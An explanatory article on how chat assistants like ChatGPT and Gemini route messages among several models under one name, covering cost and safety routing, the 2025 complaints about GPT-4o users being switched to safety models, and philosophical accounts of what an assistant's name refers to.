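# Several models behind one assistant name: identity and disclosure when each message is routed

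## How one assistant can answer with several models

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a product, and a language model writes its replies. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and then leaves fixed. Two networks with different weights are different models, even if one company trained both and gave them nearly the same name. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 are models in this sense. "ChatGPT" is an assistant name, which appears with every reply, whichever model wrote it.

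A company can use several models behind one assistant name. ChatGPT and Gemini have both, at times, switched models between messages in a single conversation. This is called routing, and the component that picks the model for each message is called a router. Companies do it mostly to save money and computing time, and sometimes for safety. As a result, a conversation that looks like an exchange with one assistant may contain replies from two or more models. It is then not obvious what the assistant's name refers to, or whether any one thing has been present throughout the conversation.

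### What happens to one message

A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, and the model keeps no record of the replies it has written. The conversation stays coherent because the product stores its text, called the transcript, and sends it back to the model with every new message. (Providers often cache earlier computation and may trim or summarise a very long conversation, but the principle is the same.) The company places a system prompt before the transcript. This is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that typically gives the assistant's name, the date, the tone to adopt and the available tools.

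With a router in place, a message takes roughly this path:

1. The user sends the message, and the product adds it to the transcript.
2. A router examines it. The router may be a fixed rule ("this user has no quota left"), or a classifier, which is a small program trained to sort inputs into categories. A classifier usually gives a score, say 0.93 for "signs of acute distress", and the product compares the score with a threshold.
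3. The router picks a model.
4. That model receives the system prompt and the transcript as text, and computes everything else afresh. Whatever the previous model had worked out internally and not written down stays behind.
5. The reply appears under the shared name and joins the transcript, where the next model will find it.

A low threshold in step 2 sends many harmless messages to the other model, and a high one fails to send some that need it. No setting avoids both errors unless the classifier is perfect.

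In step 4, the transcript usually labels each passage by role (instructions, user, or assistant) but not by the model that wrote it. A model that takes over mid-conversation therefore receives the earlier replies with the same label its own would have.

### A sample conversation

Suppose a product has two models, A and B. Model A handles ordinary requests. The company has trained model B with particular care for conversations about mental health, and the router sends a message to B when the classifier's distress score passes the threshold. A user starts writing a job application.

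| Turn | What the user writes | Model that answers | What that model receives besides the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a draft of a cover letter for a job in a library | A | The first message |
| 2 | Asks for a shorter second paragraph | A | Turn 1 and the new message |
| 3 | Asks whether the opening sentence sounds stiff | A | Turns 1–2 and the new message |
| 4 | Mentions hardly sleeping since losing the last job, and seeing no point in any of this | B | Turns 1–3, with replies all by A, and the new message |
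| 5 | Says thank you and goes back to the letter | A | Turns 1–4, including B's reply, and the new message |
| 6 | Asks whether it was the same assistant that answered about the sleeplessness | A | Turns 1–5 and the new message |

In turn 4, model B writes a sympathetic reply, gives a crisis line number, and says it will ask how the user is doing before they finish the letter. A different model takes over between turns 3 and 4, and again between turns 4 and 5. Unless the product marks these handoffs, the user sees six replies from one assistant. From turn 5 on, model A's transcript contains a first-person promise that model A didn't write.

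### Four reasons for changing the model

A different model answers turn 4 because of what the user disclosed. This is one of four reasons for switching models. The reasons differ in who benefits and in whether they depend on the content of the message.

**Difficulty and cost.** Large models that reason at length before answering are slow and expensive, and most messages do not need them. In a hypothetical case where a fast model costs 1 unit per message, a reasoning model costs 10, and four in five messages are easy, sending everything to the reasoning model costs 10 units per message, while sending the easy messages to the fast model lowers the average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. For a message *x*, the router could estimate the quality *q*(*m*, *x*) of the answer each model *m* would give, and pick the model with the highest value of *q*(*m*, *x*) − λ*c*(*m*, *x*), where *c* is the cost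 and λ is how much quality the company will give up to save one unit of it. Real routers need not compute this formula, but routing always involves some such trade-off, which the company sets.

Safety routing sends a message to another model when a classifier judges its content sensitive or risky. According to the 3 October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT's router had been sending "sensitive parts of conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI then retrained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, until it handled such messages as well as they did, and began routing them there because it answers sooner. Safety routing therefore differs from difficulty routing in more than its trigger, since it can serve its purpose by sending messages to a faster model. It also applied when users had picked another non-reasoning model by hand, which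 accounted for a large part of their complaints in September 2025.

**Fallback after a block.** Products also run safety checks that can block a request. OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warns that, with GPT-5.6 models, some higher-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity may be refused or face extra checks, and that the safeguards occasionally catch legitimate requests. When a request is blocked, a product can stop there or run it again on another model, perhaps a less capable one that the company worries about less, so that a student with an innocent question about bacteria still gets an answer. Anthropic's Claude can do this, and it notifies the user.

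**Fallback after a usage limit.** When a user reaches the usage limit for one model, the assistant can switch to another, regardless of what the message says. OpenAI says that users on the $200 ChatGPT plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro are moved automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. Earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI made a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but those users could not choose it from the menu.

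Gemini has the same arrangement. 9to5Google, a technology news site, quoted Google in May 2026 as telling users that their choice of model would persist until they changed it or hit a cap "that triggers an automatic fallback to a lighter model". Users can't easily predict when they will hit the cap, because Google moved that month to limits based on computing effort, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat. A user in a long conversation will therefore reach the fallback sooner. Google can also run short of capacity. The technology site Beebom noticed Gemini answering with its "Thinking" model instead of Pro when demand for Pro was high.

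A fallback can be disclosed to users and require their consent. When OpenAI added a smaller model to its coding tool Codex in late 2025, the tool offered to switch users to that model once they had used 90 per cent of their five-hour allowance, according to OpenAI's announcement. It switched only if the user accepted.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI described its difficulty router in the system card for GPT-5, which launched in August 2025. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. This one presents GPT-5 as "a unified system" made up of a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The two models are labeled gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and each has a mini version that takes over after the user reaches a usage limit. The name GPT-5 in ChatGPT therefore covered four models,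 plus a "pro" setting that ran gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation. OpenAI matched each model to a predecessor, with gpt-5-main succeeding GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking succeeding the reasoning model o3. Users had previously chosen between named models themselves, and the router took over much of that choice.

The router weighed four things:

- the type of conversation;
- how complex the request was;
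- whether the answer would need tools, such as web search;
- explicit intent, for which OpenAI's example is a user who writes "think hard about this".

The router took explicit intent into account, so users could steer it with a phrase, but only those who knew about the router would have had a reason to try.

OpenAI trained the router continuously on what it called real signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred a given response, and measured correctness. When a user gets a quick answer and then switches manually to the reasoning model, that suggests the router chose wrongly. Preference rates and correctness show whether the more expensive model would have done any better. These signals measure how good the answer was but not whether the user knew which model wrote it, so a good answer from an unannounced model counts as a success. Because the training is continuous, the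 same message could also go to one model in August and another in October, even if neither model had changed.

The system card also mentions a plan to merge these abilities into one model "in the near future". OpenAI has since done this for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, according to its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. One model now gives them both instant replies and longer reasoning. When they ask for more thought, the same weights run for longer, and the replies may read differently without a switch between models.

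### Mixture-of-experts and version changes

Many large models contain a different kind of router, and the shared word causes confusion. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers are divided into many parallel blocks called "experts". For each token, a small gating component scores the experts in a layer, activates only a few of them and combines their outputs. This again saves computation, since most of the network is idle at any given moment. But the gate selects experts for each token at each of these layers, and the developer trains the experts and the gate together as one set of weights.

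Latent.Space's *GPT-5's Router* (2025), a newsletter article published on launch day, compared the two and called the new design a "Mixture of Models". It argued that any system with different paths for different inputs has a router somewhere, and that the remaining differences are in terminology and the "thickness" of the routing layer.

This is fair as a point about engineering economy, but it does not apply to the question of who or what answered. An expert block cannot write a reply. It transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, and all the experts are parts of one continuous computation that ends in one model's output. Models A and B in the sample conversation can each write the whole reply alone. They may have had different training, with different cut-off dates and a different manner, and only text passes between them. The best evidence for the difference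 is in the same article, which lists the router, the fast model and the reasoning model as places where a fault in GPT-5 could lie. Engineers can repair any of these without changing the others, which is possible only because they are separate.

Routing also differs from replacing an old version. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing GPT-5.1 conversations continued on newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant. If a user began one of those conversations on 10 March and resumed it on 12 March, the model changed partway through the transcript, as in turn 4. But OpenAI announced that change, applied it to everyone at once, and did not reverse it. With routing, both models stay in service, and a conversation can pass from A to B and back to A within a minute, for one user but not another.

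### Automatic switching in late 2026

Routing by difficulty has been retreating in one of the two largest chat products and advancing in the other.

On 9 October 2026 Google stopped letting people without a Gemini subscription choose their model. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported that "Auto" is the only entry left in their menu. According to HelenTech's *Gemini アプリ、無料ユーザーは「自動モード」のみに。回答の深さを選ぶ 3 段階も追加* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, Auto picks a model for each prompt. Most prompts go to Flash-Lite, the fastest, and those that call for deeper reasoning may go to Flash or Pro. It is unclear how often the larger models are used, because an earlier headline on the same site said the free plan was limited to Flash-Lite. If that headline was right, free users would nearly always get the same small model, although the label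 "Auto" suggests a choice among several.

Coding tools differ in how much of the choice of model they leave to the user. The developers of Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, explained in the GitHub discussion *So, how exactly does Gemini CLI decide between Pro and Flash?* that people who logged in with a Google account got a blend of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Flash. They wanted to send simple steps, such as starting a server, to Flash and keep Pro for work like writing tests. Flash might also decide what to do after a failed step, or check that Pro's answer had met the request. Two models could therefore contribute to what the user saw as one reply. That was the design in the Gemini 2.5 period, more than a year ago. OpenAI's Codex leaves more of the choice to the user. Its desktop version keeps whatever model the user selected manually, according to OpenAI's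 *ChatGPT release notes* for 22 September 2026.

Automatic switching in ChatGPT lasted, in some form, for about a year on the main paid plans. Under GPT-5.5, OpenAI still told users that a complex request sent to Instant, the quick setting, might go to Thinking. OpenAI ended such switching for free users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide on 14 September 2026. In 2025, users could also trigger a switch by asking ChatGPT to "think harder", but OpenAI notes in a version of its help article on GPT-6 that this no longer moves the request to a different thinking level.

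As of late November 2026, a subscriber on one of ChatGPT's consumer plans who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Pro level, according to OpenAI. The newer GPT-6.2 is replacing Sol as it reaches each account. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna whether or not they press the button for harder questions.

The business plans have kept more of the earlier automatic routing. In ChatGPT Business, OpenAI can still add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, unless the user turns this off. For large organisations and universities, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes an exception for workspaces set up for specialised medical routing, and adds that older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. ChatGPT Voice runs on models named GPT-Live, but since September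 2026 OpenAI has let it use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it has to search or reason through a harder question. The user can choose the model in advance.

OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety when it ended automatic switching for difficulty. The 14 September entry announcing that change contains the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and the version of the help article with the remark about "think harder" has a similar one. The version current on 27 November 2026 has no such sentence, but this is weak evidence that the practice has ended, since OpenAI announced no such change in its release notes through October. OpenAI also doesn't specify what a switch for safety now involves. Because GPT-6 Sol is behind both Instant and Extra High, a switch could mean a different model, as in turn 4 of the sample conversation, or only the same model thinking for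 longer.

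## The 2025 complaints about ChatGPT's safety routing

In late September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT found that a different model was answering some of their messages. Some of them had already protested in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users after that outcry. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 X posts tagged #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the outcry, found that users described the removal as if they had lost a trusted colleague. They also complained of losing a tool they had spent a lot of effort fitting into their work.

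After that, anyone who used GPT-4o had chosen it deliberately. Plus subscribers had to turn on a setting called "Show legacy models" and then pick GPT-4o from the menu, according to *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), a post on the site TinyApps.

### From the announcement to Turley's statement

On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send messages in some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave signs of acute distress as an example. The announcement takes up one paragraph of OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a post mainly about expert advisers and parental controls. In that paragraph, OpenAI didn't give a start date or say whether ChatGPT would mark the rerouted replies.

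Users noticed the change on 25 or 26 September, according to an unattributed account reproduced in *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users*. The menu still showed the model they had picked, but the replies came from GPT-5's thinking or mini models. On 27 September a thread on X traced some of the replies to a model with an unfamiliar name, gpt-5-chat-safety.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X. Wu dates the statement to 27 September in Coordinated Universal Time. Other accounts give 28 September, the day Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced it. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model "designed to handle these contexts with extra care". Routing was per message, and any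 switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". Turley compared this to how ChatGPT had routed hard questions since GPT-5 launched.

Critics saw a shift between the two statements, from acute distress to anything emotional. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as an extension of the original plan. The September post was broader than that reading suggests, since OpenAI gave acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation, not the definition. But a subscriber who read the post would reasonably have expected routing during a crisis, not after a complaint about a bad day.

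Some users also disputed that the switch was temporary. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a Plus subscriber described chats that moved to a heavily restricted GPT-5 and stayed there, whichever model the subscriber selected and whatever they discussed next. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to a "safety routing" test, while the subscriber suspected a bug. A third possibility is that the router reads the earlier transcript along with each new message, so one emotional passage could trigger the switch again on every later turn. Routing would then be per-message, as Turley described it, but the switch would still seem permanent to the user.

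### What users could see

Press reports described the switch as hidden. The Decoder wrote that users weren't notified. In TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield reported that it was "not particularly clear when the switches happen" and quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater".

Several of the complaints on OpenAI's own forum nevertheless mention a label. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes replies repeatedly marked "GPT-5 used" in the middle of conversations, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. In *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a user reports seeing GPT-5 listed under more than 90 per cent of replies and cites ChatGPT's label as evidence that OpenAI was passing GPT-5 off as GPT-4o.

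OpenAI described the label in a help article. In October, a forum user named Diana (2025) complained in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat, and a participant in the discussion replied with passages from the article. It explains that users will "sometimes" see a note under a reply, beginning "Used GPT-5", when ChatGPT has sent a sensitive message to another model. It also warns that the assistant can be wrong about which model is answering, and tells users to go by the note. This advice is in tension with Turley's statement, which said users could find out by asking the assistant.

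It is unclear how many people saw the note. A subscriber in Diana's thread reported that the mobile app showed nothing, and that on a desktop computer there was a small "i" icon that showed the name GPT-5 only when the user hovered over it. It is also unclear when OpenAI introduced the note. Turley didn't mention one in September, and the discussion quoting the help article dates from October. OpenAI may have added the note in response to the protests, or it may have been there on some devices from the start.

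The routing may have been "silent" in its first days, but that word is too strong for the whole period. By mid-October, users could often find out which model had written a reply, but only after receiving it and only on some devices, and the menu still showed the name of a different model.

The label also doesn't show why the model changed, so a user who sees GPT-4o in the menu and GPT-5 under the reply can't tell safety routing from other causes. In the thread where one user counted GPT-5 under 90 per cent of replies, another got GPT-5 thinking mini whatever they selected, including other GPT-5 settings, which looks more like a usage limit or a fault than safety routing. Several people in Diana's thread were sure that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to save money. This is doubtful for the September routing, because reasoning models usually cost more to run than chat models. It became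 more plausible after 3 October, when OpenAI began sending these messages to the faster GPT-5 Instant.

### The evidence for gpt-5-chat-safety

The name gpt-5-chat-safety comes from data that ChatGPT attaches to each reply but does not normally display. The most detailed account is by Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a report that a user published on 28 September. Lex examined the data for 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Three fields mattered:

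- one recorded that an automatic switcher was enabled;
- one recorded that the switcher had decided which model would answer;
- "model_slug", a short internal name for the model that answered, read "gpt-5-chat-safety".

This is good evidence that ChatGPT was switching models on its servers. The fields are OpenAI's own, The Decoder reported that other users had found the same thing, and Turley confirmed the switching. The Decoder also mentioned a second name, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to appear when a request might involve something illegal.

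The name is much weaker evidence of what the model was. A slug could stand for a network with its own weights, or for GPT-5 Instant with a different system prompt. Turley's description of a GPT-5 "designed to handle these contexts" fits either.

Lex's conclusions about what triggered the router are weaker still. Lex argued that any emotional or personal language could set it off, and the best evidence is a pair of similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for the assistant, went to gpt-5-chat-safety. This suggests the wording mattered, but the requests came at different points in a conversation, and something earlier may have triggered the router. Lex didn't repeat the test. All 48 exchanges came from one user with one unusual persona, and another language model, DeepSeek V3.1,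 parsed the data. Lex had also selected GPT-5 Auto, a setting that lets the router choose the model, so the report doesn't document the case that angered most people, in which ChatGPT overrode a deliberate choice of GPT-4o.

Users have since found a simpler way to see which model replied. In 2026, a subscriber who had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking but kept getting GPT-5.4 Thinking exported their ChatGPT conversations. They reported in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that the file had separate fields for the default model and the "resolved" model, and that the two differed on every message. The case had no evident link to safety, but it suggests that OpenAI now records which model produced each reply in a form it could show to users.

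Harmless messages would have reached the safety model even if OpenAI had tuned the router well, because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all other messages, then in a million messages it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 9,995, or about 22 harmless messages for each real one. OpenAI made the same point about its own measurements, writing that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to find enough of the real cases. So the many reports of trivial triggers don't show that the router was malfunctioning, because catching most of the real cases also meant rerouting people who write emotionally for other reasons.

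### What the complaints presuppose

Users often made several complaints in one post, but the complaints rest on different ideas of who or what had been answering.

Many users objected that OpenAI had overridden a choice they were paying for. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* includes a request for a way to "hard-lock" a conversation to GPT-4o, and the subscriber with the stuck chats wanted an opt-out. This complaint treats "GPT-4o" as the name of a particular model that the user had ordered. It doesn't depend on the model being a person. A nurse in *There’s been no official announcement, no consent* compared her fondness for GPT-4o to her fondness for a favourite pen, and a customer can reasonably object when a shop swaps the pen they bought for another, even a better one.

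The complaint about notice is more modest. It assumes that there is a fact about which model wrote each reply, and that users will think it was the one they selected unless ChatGPT tells them otherwise. Someone could accept every switch the router made and still object that the menu was misleading. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* asks for documentation of when and why a switch happens, not for GPT-4o itself.

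Other users objected to how the conversation changed. The same user wrote that in emotional or creative exchanges the tone became "more filtered, less spontaneous", and the thread lost its continuity. This complaint assumes that the user had been dealing with one continuing partner, or at least one recognisable character. It could mean either that the usual partner seemed to have turned cold or that a stranger seemed to have replaced it. A user who knows about the router will probably have the second experience, and one who doesn't will have the first.

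Tone is also poor evidence of a switch. Diana thought that GPT-4o itself had deteriorated around 9 October, and scored its writing 14 out of 14 before and 4 out of 14 after, on a personal scale. Another user replied that GPT-5 was secretly writing the responses. Either explanation could account for the flat prose, so the prose couldn't show which was right.

The last complaint was that OpenAI was treating adults as children. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. The comparison was easy to make because OpenAI launched actual parental controls on 29 September, according to *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Less than two weeks before the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a post that included the principle of treating adult users like adults, and Lex quoted it back at the company.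 This complaint was about OpenAI judging from a few sentences that a user needed special handling, and it hardly mattered which model answered.

One way to separate these complaints is to ask which would survive if OpenAI had done something slightly different.

| Complaint | ChatGPT announces each switch before the reply | The second model writes exactly as GPT-4o would | GPT-4o keeps answering, with a hidden instruction to be more careful |
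|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI overrode a paid choice | Survives | Survives | Goes, since the chosen model answers |
| No clear notice | Goes | Survives, and users can no longer detect the switch by reading | Becomes a complaint about the hidden instruction |
| The tone changed in an emotional exchange | Survives | Goes | Survives |
| Adults treated as children | Survives | Mostly goes, though OpenAI still classifies the user | Survives |

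No single change resolves all four complaints. For example, keeping GPT-4o and instructing it to be careful would have given users the model they chose, but it wouldn't have helped those who were upset about tone.

It is hard to say how many ChatGPT users shared these complaints. Reddit posts about chatbots tend to be critical anyway. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) classified 38 per cent of the posts it analysed as negative and 20 per cent as positive. But the protest lasted into November, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments and that the biggest grievance was still routing without consent. Users who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were now getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after venting about work or describing a fight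 in Dungeons & Dragons. The Decoder added that the forum attracts unusually engaged users and that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models.

### OpenAI's reasons and its evidence

OpenAI's original argument, in its post of 2 September, was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than chat models do and are harder for users to talk out of those guidelines. That would matter in a long, emotional conversation. OpenAI has also faced court cases over distressed users, which it discusses in *Update on mental health related work*.

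OpenAI published the measurements on 27 October, after a month of complaints, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company reported working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, analysed conversations and rated replies. It confirmed that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to "safer models". The GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October came out of this work.

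The most relevant result for GPT-4o users is a comparison in which clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in all three areas:

| Type of conversation | Replies rated | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
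| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 507 | 42% |

Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The rating of any single reply is therefore open to dispute, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain differences of this size across several hundred replies.

OpenAI's headline figure, a reduction of 65 to 80 per cent in replies that fall short of its standards, compares the October version of GPT-5 with the version of 15 August, not with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives automated test scores for the same two versions, with language models as the graders. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent on mental health and from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent on emotional reliance. These jumps probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling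 badly.

The August score gives some support to the September routing. If GPT-5 Instant was handling hard mental health cases that badly, OpenAI had reason to send them elsewhere while it retrained the model. But neither document gives a score for gpt-5-chat-safety, and the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o used the new GPT-5. The evidence is therefore quite good for sending a distressed GPT-4o user's message to GPT-5 after 3 October, but OpenAI published nothing comparable for the week or so in which the protests began.

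Clinicians rated the quality of the replies, but OpenAI reported no test of how switching models mid-conversation affects a distressed person who has been confiding in one of them. A better reply might justify that disruption, and very likely does for someone in immediate danger. The benefit was smaller for the harmless messages that the router also redirected.

Part of the dispute was about values, and no test could have resolved it. By OpenAI's standards, the model succeeds when it steers an attached user towards other people. Some GPT-4o users disliked that. Their complaint was that OpenAI shouldn't apply those standards to them, not that GPT-5 failed to meet the standards.

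An outside study suggests that users may have misdescribed what changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and found that the newer models differed in how they handled risk, not in how empathetic they were. GPT-5-mini isn't the model OpenAI named for these conversations, so the finding applies only loosely. It would still explain how clinicians could prefer replies that users called cold.

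OpenAI partly conceded the charge of paternalism. On 14 October, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, according to a timeline of 2025 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). He promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. This addressed the complaint about tone, but not the demand that the router respect users' choice of model.

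### How the dispute ended

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. Their messages now went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose Thinking. OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, that the change was "to maximize choice", but cost and speed probably mattered more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites Altman's figures from shortly after the launch of GPT-5, when the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. That added to OpenAI's costs, and a source familiar with the matter said that the wait for answers, sometimes minutes long, had reduced ChatGPT's daily users.

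Both articles also report that OpenAI stopped sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, on the grounds that GPT-5.2 Instant now handled them better. The Decoder presents this as part of the change for free and Go users, and says that Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. Much of this was not new, because OpenAI had begun moving such messages to GPT-5 Instant on 3 October. Its release note made no exception for particular plans.

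The December change therefore did not address the complaints of Plus subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o. It applied to other plans and to a different kind of switching, and OpenAI did not promise to leave sensitive messages with the selected model, so the subscribers who had complained most about the router still had it.

Their dispute ended when OpenAI retired the model. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and had lost access in August. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised fewer "preachy" responses and repeated its principle of "treating adults like adults". It had also begun to estimate which users were under 18, which in theory allows it to be stricter only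 with teenagers.

Business, enterprise and university customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can still use a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They could also use the later version, which ChatGPT users had known in 2025, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on 17 February. Wu found no permanent copy of that version on offer.

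## What the assistant's name could refer to

In turn 6 of the sample conversation, the user asks whether the same assistant answered about the sleeplessness. Model B wrote that reply and model A is answering now, so the answer is no if "the assistant" means a model and yes if it means the product. People who complained about losing GPT-4o could at least name the model they wanted. "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" are vaguer, and such a name could refer to at least seven things.

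In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. The system need not have a mind. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some quasi-beliefs. Congdon thinks it is too easy to meet for quasi-beliefs to tell us much about language models. But the low standard is useful for a question about names, because we can ask which candidate answered in turn 4 without first deciding whether any of them thinks.

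### Seven candidates

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper about which parts of a language-model system might count as minds, defines the model as the abstract function specified by an architecture and a set of weights. The weights explain much of what is distinctive about a reply, and "GPT-4o" already names something of this kind. But a function does nothing until a machine runs it. Chalmers also objects that a model doesn't change over a conversation, and that its behavior varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

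The hardware is the particular machinery that runs the model over some period. Unlike the abstract model, it is a concrete object that causes the reply. But one server usually handles many conversations at once, and successive messages in a conversation may go to different servers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, imagines one step running in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Birch concludes that nobody is there throughout, and calls the user's impression that somebody is the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

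A virtual instance is one model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. Chalmers defends the reality of virtual instances by comparing them to an Amazon shopping cart. No single computer holds the cart, but a customer can put a book in it and find the book there later, and nobody concludes that the cart is unreal. The idea of a virtual instance fits an ordinary unrouted conversation well. In a routed conversation, the instance ends when a different model takes over, so the user in turn 4 would be talking to something new without having done anything to cause the change.

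Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history, including the latest message and reply, as context. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Strictly, its parts are slices of instances, each covering one step of the conversation. The thread matches the user's experience of a single conversation with a single memory. Congdon objects that almost anything could then hold a thread together. One could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and Congdon expects that the text would still make sense, but has not tested this. If passing on the text is all that matters, it's hard to see why that mixture wouldn't also count as one interlocutor. Beckmann and Butlin also reject the thread, but because a new model replaces the old one's internal states.

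The name could refer to the character, meaning the stable, recognisable profile of traits, values and manner that the replies show. This is plausible because users describe, miss and become attached to the character. Birch would say that it has no more existence than Frodo Baggins. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that, unlike Frodo, who can't answer his readers, a chatbot responds to what the user has just written. That is true, but what responds could be a running model that produces the character's lines, rather than the character itself.

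Beckmann and Butlin offer two ways to define the character more concretely, in terms of what happens inside a model. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. On their model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce that persona, wherever they operate. Suppose a user has grown attached to a persona called Aura, loses the account, and gets the same model to behave like Aura again. The model-persona view implies that the user has got Aura back.

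The routed system is the router together with all the models it can choose among. OpenAI was describing this when it called GPT-5 "a unified system". The system is present in all six turns, including when one model replaces another. But its boundaries are unclear. Free users and subscribers get different sets of models under the same name, and it isn't obvious whether the safety classifier, the stored transcript or a model that never answers this user should count as part of the system.

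The remaining candidate is the company, OpenAI, which trains the models, writes the system prompt, sets the router's thresholds and owns the name "ChatGPT". It is also the only candidate that a customer can sue. A less obvious argument for it comes from *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, and that the names in them refer to things because of what the designers intended. If replies get their meaning from their designers' intentions, there is some case for treating the designers' employer as the speaker. But nobody at OpenAI wrote the reply in turn 4 or knows that this user is applying for a job in a library.

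### Chalmers's five requirements

Chalmers set out five requirements for an interlocutor, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise:

- interactivity: it actually processes the messages and produces the replies;
- persistence: it lasts through the conversation;
- coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together;
- faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that a theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have;
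- unity: it is a single unified system.

They extend fairly easily to routers and companies, though Chalmers did not design them for either. The table applies them to a conversation with a handoff.

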